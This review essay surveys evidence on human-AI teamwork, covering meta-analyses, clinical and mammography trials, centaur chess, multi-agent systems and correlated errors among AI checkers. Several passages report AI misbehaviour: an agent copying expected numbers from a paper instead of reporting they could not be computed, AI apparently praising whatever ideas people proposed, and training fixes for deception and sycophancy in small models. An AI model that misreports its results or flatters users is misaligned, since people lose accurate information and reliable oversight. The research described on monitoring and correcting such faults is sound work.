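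The result is less certain for creation tasks, in which participants produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, instead of choosing from a list. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons came from these tasks, and their average gain could easily be zero, although MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, says that teams were often better than either partner at creative work. The evidence that creation tasks went better than decision tasks is stronger, since that difference was statistically significant.

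Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that sort images or predict numbers. ChatGPT came out only seven months before the search period ended. So while the meta-analysis shows that people often use a fixed recommendation badly, it provides little evidence about working with a system that can answer questions, write a draft or run a program.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Almost all of the experiments were new. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, also measured AI alone, and in those the team scored 0.35 below the better of the person and the AI working alone (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

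The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap so much that it may not have changed. More importantly, the loss did not disappear once the AI could hold a conversation. Working alone, people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, but AI did clearly better on decision tasks.

When people and AI handled different parts of the task, teams did better compared with both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. The 2024 analysis included four comparisons of this kind, with an average gain of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The new result is more encouraging, but it does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Researchers may choose this design for tasks that already suit it. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many possible factors, so one or two could look important by chance.

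AI agents did nearly all the work on the update, from finding papers to copying out the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They accept only peer-reviewed papers, so the analysis will always lag behind the newest models. Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, which would make the augmentation figure of 0.53 too high.

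### Whether participants had a chance to learn

Berger and colleagues think the result of the 2024 meta-analysis is too pessimistic. They re-examined its 74 studies for the effect of feedback. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session without practising first.

The latest version of the re-analysis, from August 2026, compares experiments that told participants the right answers with those that did not. The figures are again Hedges' g against the better partner, with 95% intervals:

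| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

Both averages with feedback are positive, but both intervals include zero, and the more promising average, +0.30, is based on only 24 comparisons. The evidence that feedback helps is stronger than the evidence that it produces synergy, but even the evidence that it helps is indirect, because no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others.

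Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case in three studies that had published enough detail. Where there were useful clues about who was right, participants gradually came to rely more on the better-performing AI. This reduces the team's loss, but for synergy people also have to recognise when the AI is wrong, which is harder to learn from 30 examples.

### Rare and costly errors

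A reviewer of the 2024 meta-analysis raised a different objection, that average scores barely reflect unusual cases. In comments published in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, the reviewer accepted that AI often beats people on average, for example in reading X-rays, but said hospitals keep doctors involved because they worry about the unusual cases. The reviewer added that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

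The reviewer raised this objection to an early draft that covered 25 papers, but it also applies to the final version. Suppose an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases. A participant who judges 30 cases has a 3% chance of seeing one. An experiment with so few cases could find that people make the team worse on average, without including the rare mistake that would have justified employing them.

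This is a good reason not to remove people from dangerous work based on an average result, but it doesn't show that people catch rare mistakes. A reviewer who sees hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop looking closely. Testing whether reviewers catch rare mistakes would take much longer experiments, or experiments in which researchers deliberately insert serious errors.

### Conversation and one-way advice

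One recent study that also tested AI alone did find synergy. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first worked alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5% right. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71% right alone, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, got 39%. People working with either model did better than people alone and better than that model alone. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised them by 16.

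People also improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. For example, a model that chooses the wrong answer can still supply a useful formula. But a conversation gives the model several chances at a question, and different wording may lead it to a better answer. A second AI could also ask follow-up questions, so the experiment does not show that the partner had to be a person.

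Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and its explanation but could not reply. Teams again did better on average. People gained from the AI's advice when it was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse with its advice than without it. They captured only 21% to 38% of the improvement available to someone who always knew when to trust the AI. On logic questions from a law-school entrance test, it was unclear whether the team's advantage over the better partner would extend to questions outside the study.

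The contrast suggests that conversation helps, although the two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions alone. People whose messages showed they were considering what information the model had did better than others when working with it, but not when working alone. This skill might still matter with stronger models, but there would be less room to use it on these questions, because today's leading models would probably answer almost all of the mathematics and physics ones correctly.

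### Diagnosis by doctors and language models

Three medical studies using written cases show how much the method of combining answers matters. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work on up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

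The doctors chose what to ask GPT-4, and many had little experience with it. When the researchers tested the model alone, they gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. The trial therefore compared expert use of the model with ordinary use. GPT-4 was better at diagnosis than the doctors, but access to it did little for those who did not know how to use it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a different procedure in a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The new procedure produced clear augmentation, which simple access had not, but it did not produce synergy.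 The difference between the teams and the AI was too small to be sure that the clinicians had made the AI's answers worse.

Doctors added more when nobody had to choose between their diagnosis and the AI's. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) had five language models diagnose more than 2,000 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed. A program then merged the ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. When the models missed the correct diagnosis, a doctor had often listed it.

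This is better evidence for a human contribution than most experiments offer, because the mixed groups also beat a group made up only of AIs. It supports the view that differences in members' errors matter more than their average skill. But the doctors only voted, and a formula combined their answers with the models'. They did not supervise the models or have the final say. The models were also several generations old by late 2026. If newer ones now find diagnoses that only doctors listed before, the mixed groups' advantage will have shrunk.

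Complete synergy seems to be uncommon in medicine more generally. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. AI usually improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than the researchers expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed the case to the other.

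### Breast-cancer screening

The largest medical trial of this kind involved about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Swedish screening. In the other group, AI rated each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk.

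Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, although that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

This is strong evidence of augmentation, because radiologists using the AI found more cancers in real patients with fewer readings. It is not evidence of synergy, because no group had AI alone decide which women to call back. The software alone might have found fewer cancers than the radiologists who used it, or it might have found more, perhaps with many extra false alarms. Researchers could estimate its performance afterwards because it rated every mammogram in the AI group, but they would first have to choose the risk score at which a woman should return for more tests.

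The trial made the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to buy the software, but finding out whether radiologists will still improve on the best available software requires a different one.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), a well-known experiment on teamwork, has the same gap. It studied 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Participants spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts rated the quality of each proposal without knowing which group had produced it.

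| | Improvement in quality over one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also reduced the effect of professional background on the ideas people proposed. Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a similar mixture.

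Once a person had AI, adding a colleague made almost no difference to average quality, but it may have raised the chance of producing one of the best proposals. A single person without AI had a 5.8% chance of reaching the top tenth. That chance was 9.2 percentage points higher for pairs with AI and only about two points higher for one person with AI, although the difference between the two AI groups was not quite statistically significant.

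None of the groups consisted of AI alone, so the experiment cannot show what the people added to it. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the sentences the AI had written, while others used none. Those who kept most of the sentences may still have contributed by steering the AI through many drafts, but the amount they kept makes a comparison with AI alone important. The researchers could have made this comparison cheaply by giving GPT-4 the same business problems and sending its proposals to the same experts.

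In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, everyone produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for participants with AI and 20% for a random choice. The researchers suggest that the AI may have praised whatever people proposed, or that people thought less carefully about ideas they had not worked out themselves. The AI groups still ended up with better proposals because their initial ideas were better. But working with AI may make people worse at choosing ideas, which is worrying if choosing is the part of research they are supposed to keep.

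### Checking published research

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) came closer to a three-way comparison on research work in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social-science study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors, and propose and run two robustness checks, extra calculations that test whether a finding depends on one particular choice.

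The first group worked without AI. The second group could use ChatGPT however they liked. The third had to let ChatGPT lead. People in this group could not read the article, data or code themselves, and could only pass files to ChatGPT, ask it questions and run the code it gave them.

| Outcome | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
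| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minutes to first major error | 111 | 130 | 153 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Minutes to first minor error | 142 | 140 | 158 |
| Proposed at least one good check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% |
| Ran two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

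AI assistance did not measurably improve any of these outcomes. The only clear difference between the first two groups was that teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors. Much of that advantage came from teams using the statistical program Stata. Members of AI-assisted teams later said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no speedup.

Even so, teams across all three groups missed an average of 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about. This is a reason to doubt that human reviewers will catch rare mistakes, although the teams had only a day and no reward for doing well.

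The AI-led group only approximates AI working alone. A person had to carry files and error messages back and forth, but was not allowed to use their own understanding to help the model when it got stuck. The study came out in May 2026, but the teams worked between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than today's models. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do.

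*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents with no human help on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 93.4% of the tasks and got every task right for 78% of the papers, compared with 62.1% and 35.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude fixed problems such as missing software and broken file paths, which were common reasons GPT-5.3-Codex failed.

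These figures cannot simply replace the 37% in the table, because the papers were different and no people attempted the same tasks. But both studies used results that the organisers had already reproduced, so the large improvement is unlikely to come only from easier material. The main reason in 2024 for preferring people for this part of the work has largely gone, at least with the better of the two agents.

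The case for a human checker is stronger where the right response is to report a problem. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the research files. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published paper, Claude's score on those ten fell to 63%, because it tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the number could not be calculated. The test did not include looking for mistakes in the original code, the task where people without AI had the clearest lead in 2024.

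## Chess as a long record of human-computer teams

Better models can overturn a result about human-AI teams within two years, as they did with a result on reproducing published research. Chess has a much longer record. Its rules and scoring stayed the same while programs went from weaker than the best players to far stronger. People and programs also began competing as partners in 1998. People who expect humans to keep a role alongside AI cite those contests more often than any other example.

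### From León to the amateurs of 2005

Vinge proposed tournaments for human-computer teams in 1993. Five years later Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, tried the idea in León, Spain. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games of what he called Advanced Chess, each with a computer to consult. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before León, but that they drew 3–3 with computers. He concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. No program played alone in León, so the match could not show whether either man with a computer played better than the computer would have alone.

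In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any computers and any human help. Teams of humans and computers are known as centaurs. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered, each with several computers. According to Kasparov, the centaurs dominated even the strongest programs playing alone, including Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the freestyle tournament using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Without computers, a player rated that much lower would score about one point in every 300 games.

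Kasparov wrote that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Writers on AI still repeat this lesson.

The second half of that lesson rests on little evidence. The final consisted of one win and three draws, so a single game decided it. Cramton and Stephen also had a skill that their low chess ratings did not measure. Stephen had played hundreds of practice games on Playchess with the opening that won the decisive game, and both men knew well how their programs tended to play.

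*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, published by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan in 2013, gives more evidence that centaurs could match or beat programs. It compares 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by programs alone, using a newer program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but slightly less than half of the top places for smallest average error. Many of the programs with the smallest errors had played test matches with more thinking time than the centaurs had, so the comparison probably understates how well the centaurs played.

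### What the person contributed

Cramton and Stephen explained their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their account, particularly of the game that decided the final, shows four separate contributions:

- **Preparing openings.** They chose a line that Dobrov was unlikely to have studied. On move 16 they played a move that Stephen had found in a correspondence game, in a position that opening books considered safe for Black.
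- **Choosing between engines.** An engine is the part of a chess program that selects moves. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, examined them separately and compared the verdicts of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They also knew how each engine tended to evaluate different kinds of position.
- **Strategy.** On move 23 almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved the queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. Engines of the time could miss plans that paid off beyond the number of moves they looked ahead.
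- **Managing time.** Their preparation saved time early in the game, and they spent it later on working out which plans succeeded. They managed this less well in very complicated positions, and in an earlier match they came close to losing a game because they could not resolve one in time.

All four depend on the engine having weaknesses that a person can recognise. Such weaknesses become rarer as engines improve.

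### Cowen's forecast

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the labour market in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. According to a review in The American Interest (2013), he treats the mechanisation of chess as a small-scale version of what will happen in many industries. In an interview quoted by Farnam Street, he said that a practised person with a computer would usually beat a computer alone, even though computers were much stronger than people. He added a condition, according to Commoncog's summary of the book, *Average is Over*, that the machine does better by itself when the person is below a certain skill level.

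Cowen did not expect the advantage to last forever. In his November 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *What are humans still good for?*, he described players on a computer-chess forum who thought people no longer helped in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day for each move. Cowen expected better programs to erode most of what humans contributed. He thought people would stay useful longest for comparing engines, although they would have to look deeper to find serious disagreements between them, and it would become harder to know which engine to trust.

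He predicted the same for jobs such as reading medical scans. A person might correct the computer's mistakes for 13 years, taking longer each year to find one, and then suddenly add nothing. The break-even rule implies the same decline.

### Programs catch up

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 tested Cowen's forecast at almost exactly the speed the forum had discussed, 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Its 30 entrants could decide before each round whether to play as centaurs or let a program play alone. The tournament director, Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gave the results of games between centaurs and programs after 18 of the 29 rounds:

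| Program playing alone | Games | Centaur won | Drawn | Program won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 |

Counting each draw as half a point, the centaurs scored 56%. They played white, which moves first and has a slight advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. Weighting their results with each colour equally lowers the score to 54%. Two equally good sides would produce a gap as large as 24 wins to 13 about one time in ten, so the remaining advantage may have been luck.

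The evidence for synergy is weaker still, because Cryptic, a private program running on very powerful computers, scored exactly half the points in its games against centaurs. A centaur won the tournament, according to *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014), but 25 of the 30 entrants played always or mainly as centaurs, so one of them would probably have won even if centaurs had no advantage over programs playing alone.

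By then the human contribution came mostly from openings. Of the centaurs' 24 wins against programs, 20 came with White, and Nickel concluded that the centaurs' superiority almost vanished when they got no advantage from the opening. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* shows how the tournament's runner-up exploited the predictability of a program called Akhtar by preparing for a defence with which it had lost earlier in the event. The programs' owners also prepared the opening books from which their programs played, so the programs played "alone" only in the sense that nobody intervened during the game.

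People could still occasionally direct an engine to something it had overlooked. In one game, Erdogan Günes trusted several engines that evaluated a position as drawn, and he missed a win. In later tests on one computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the winning move by itself. After someone entered that move and the obvious replies, Stockfish took only about half a minute to evaluate the position as probably won. Günes could therefore have confirmed the move quickly if he had suspected it.

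Human involvement also had disadvantages. Nickel notes that centaurs spent time operating their software, while a program could use every second, including its opponent's thinking time. People also entered the wrong moves. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games that such slips spoiled, including one in which a player moved a rook to the wrong square and let the opponent keep a queen. It excludes these games when calculating how well people played. That makes sense for judging their chess, but it makes centaurs look too strong in a comparison with programs, which do not make such slips.

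In 2017 a program called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, another freestyle event, and the best centaur came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by Ozymandias and Steamhammer, gives performance ratings that a participant calculated after about 20 rounds, again adjusting for slips and lost connections. Of the ten highest-rated entrants who had played at least 18 games, five were centaurs and five were programs, and only 38 rating points separated first from tenth. That year Kasparov said he was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best programs.

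### What draws conceal

The participant put the share of drawn games in 2017 at 89%, compared with 61% in the 2014 games between centaurs and programs. With so many draws, it takes a great many games to detect a small advantage. Suppose that centaurs really are better, and win two of every three games that have a winner. An experiment would need about 70 such games to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the usual standard of statistical significance. The total number of games depends on how many end in draws:

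| Share of games drawn | Total games needed |
|---|---|
| 61% | About 180 |
| 89% | About 640 |
| 98% | About 3,500 |

More games would solve only part of the problem. Chess appears to be a draw when both sides play well, although nobody has proved it. A person might therefore improve a team's moves without changing any results, because the opponent never makes a mistake large enough to lose. The best programs mostly draw with each other. Chessdom's *Stockfish continues to dominate computer chess, wins TCEC S14* reports that 81 of the 100 games in one championship final were draws, and that Stockfish won by a single point.

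This matters most in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. The international federation does not forbid computers in its championships, and people once added a great deal at this speed. In 2005 Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, won two games and drew one against Hydra. Eight years later, the forum players Cowen cited still believed that people helped when given a day per move. But engines also make fewer errors with more time, so draws should be even more common than in faster games. A long run of draws could mean that the person contributes nothing, or that the person's contribution no longer affects the score.

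Organisers could distinguish these possibilities better by starting games from unbalanced positions and having each side play both colours. If a centaur won more often than an engine alone from the better position, or lost less often from the worse one, the human would be contributing something. The distinction doesn't matter to a player who only wants to win ordinary games, because a contribution that never changes the result doesn't help them.

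### Whether programming is in a "centaur phase"

Kasparov accepts that machines will always be better than people at chess. In a passage from his book *Deep Thinking*, quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, he calls the period of real competition "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". The period in which human-computer teams beat programs was also short, lasting from 2005 to about 2014 by Coey's (2026) dating. Coey thinks more occupations are now going through a similar period.

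Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the comparison to programming in a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He said that software was already in its "centaur phase," which might be brief. New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) gives the interview's title as "Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?"

A programmer's blog post, AJK Projects' *bet on centaurs*, argues that capable people working with AI remain the best option in many fields, including programming and chess. The writer spent 45 minutes asking Claude to explain some code and found several flaws. The flaws show that the first version needed more work, but a second AI given the same 45 minutes might have found them too. The chess results are also evidence against the writer's claim about chess, at least for games lasting a few hours.

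A stronger reason to doubt the parallel is that chess tests only one kind of work. The rules never change, the score is clear, and nobody has to decide whether checkmate is a good goal. A programmer may have to find out what customers need, choose between conflicting requests and decide which risks are acceptable. Coey represents this with a simple equation:

Y = min(A, B)

Suppose output equals the smaller of A, the work that AI can do, and B, the work that it cannot. If a company can write code for 50 new features a month but can only decide on five worth having, it produces five, and AI that could write 500 would not change that. People who do B remain necessary however good AI becomes at A. In chess, a program can choose every move, so during the game there is no work that only people can do.

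The equation does not show that AI will remain unable to do B. Research agents in 2026 still chose hypotheses badly, which suggests that research has such tasks for now, but humans once contributed strategy in chess as well. If AI learned to do B, the phase would end in programming too.

People also get slower feedback in programming than in chess. A chess player learns the result within hours and can then check every decision with an engine. Cramton and Stephen had learned when to overrule their programs through that kind of practice. A programmer may not discover a bad design for years, so people could lose the ability to improve on AI before anyone notices.

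## Groups of AIs compared with human-AI teams

Cramton and Stephen won their 2005 chess tournament partly by comparing the evaluations of two engines, a job that a third program could also do. Outside chess too, a second AI can now take the place of a person in checking or directing an AI's work. A human-AI team might therefore outperform a single AI and still do worse than a group of AIs.

### How several agents share a task

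Suppose a bank wants to know whether a planned merger is likely to succeed. A multi-agent system could approach the question in several ways:

- A lead agent divides the work. It gives news reports to one agent and company accounts to another, then combines what they find.
- Several agents each answer the whole question separately, and a program takes the most common answer.
- The agents debate. They read one another's answers, raise objections and revise until they agree or run out of rounds.
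- One agent writes the report, and a separate checker looks for mistakes in it.

Voting helps only if the agents make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single agent, at three times the cost.

### When several agents beat one

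Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each group had the same total budget for reasoning as a single agent, so it could not win just by doing more work. These are the average success rates on five of the tests:

| Task | One agent | Lead agent | Debate | Separate attempts |
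|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Programming | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

The separate attempts did not include a vote. The system simply joined the agents' outputs together, so nothing removed their mistakes.

Groups did best at financial analysis because it divides naturally into parts. One agent could follow the news while another read official filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks in sequence and covered less material.

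The planning test used the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Across all six tests, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but individual results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

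Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their results fit this rule only loosely. Debate improved office work even though a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. On the sixth test, which involved typing commands to operate a computer, adding a lead agent lowered the success rate from 34% to 28%. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

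The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, so every message between agents left noticeably less for the task itself. The experiment shows that dividing a small budget often wastes it, but it doesn't show what a large group can do with a large budget.

### Why groups of agents fail

Kim and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and others that identified 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. The causes include poor instructions, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking.

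More communication between agents can lead to more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid design, in which agents reported to a lead agent and talked directly to one another. Its rate of coordination failures was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% when agents reported only to the lead agent. Hybrid groups took about 44 turns per task, while a single agent took seven. In research by Smit and others that Kim and colleagues cite, debate between agents did not reliably beat asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

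Groups can also grow too large. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built software applications, and average token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight. In larger groups, the tokens used for coordination offset the savings. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which explains why adding programmers to a late project can delay it further. In the growth equation, a λ below 1 represents the same problem.

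### Why similar models make the same mistakes

Even a well-organised group gains little from a second opinion that repeats the first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

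A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli calculates how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

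Nine AI judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation (φ) of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models like these could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason before they answered raised the correlation, and more sophisticated ways of counting votes barely helped.

A person is more useful to such a group if their errors are less correlated with the models' errors. The table shows the effect of adding a tenth judge who is as accurate as the others, when the group weights the answers optimally. The correlations for the two people are invented.

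| Tenth judge | Correlation with each AI's errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.18 |
| Another similar AI | 0.391 | 2.21 |
| Person with partly different errors | 0.2 | 2.53 |
| Person with unrelated errors | 0 | 3.18 |

A less accurate person would add less. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. But this comparison favours people, because a human majority also decided which answers were correct.

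Models probably share errors because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. As AI improves, a second model may therefore become a less independent check on the first.

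Using a checker from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If ρ is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family, 4.2% get past both. If ρ is 0.26, the average for models from different families, 3.3% do. Halving each checker's error rate while ρ stays at 0.36 would help more than switching to models from different families, cutting the 4.2% to 2.0%.

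Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 models to judge which claims each model accepted. With one method of reading that activity, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, they both accepted 8.4% when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different ones.

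Researchers can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they can ask each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that says yes both times must be wrong once. But this test misses a model that gets both questions wrong, because its answers don't contradict each other.

### What a person can add to a group of AIs

Voting cannot produce a right answer that no model in the group gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved more than 94.8%.

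This limit cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models alone. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If the number of wrong answers to each question is always odd, all three fail on a quarter of the questions, but if it is always even, they never all fail. On the 330 problems, Chen's calculation from pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail 2.1% of the time, less than half the true rate.

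A person can raise the limit by answering some of the questions that every model gets wrong. But so can any other source of new information, such as a laboratory measurement or the programs that Ma and Zhang had a model write. A group can also exceed the limit if its agents build a new answer from several partial ones instead of choosing among finished answers.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI research on making AI safe could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident that a dangerous system was safe. Human reviewers protect against this only if they can recognise the errors, which is hardest in research that has no clear test of success.

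### Automated safety researchers

One recent experiment tested whether human ideas improve the work of a group of AI agents doing research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked groups of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct faults in small language models. Each group worked on one of ten faults, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results on a forum. They worked for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if their results no longer improved.

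For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents' methods also worked on a test they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities, a problem a second attempt might have solved.

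In a test more informative about human-AI teams, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with a human idea and 30 without one. Agents given a human idea had to try it first but could later abandon it. The two sets reached similar scores, so the human ideas made no measurable difference.

This is evidence against the value of one kind of human contribution, a starting idea. All the agents had read the same literature, much of which people wrote, and nobody guided them once they had started. People also chose the faults and designed the tests. The study therefore doesn't show that agents could do without human judgment where no good test exists, and agents' research judgment was weak in other experiments.

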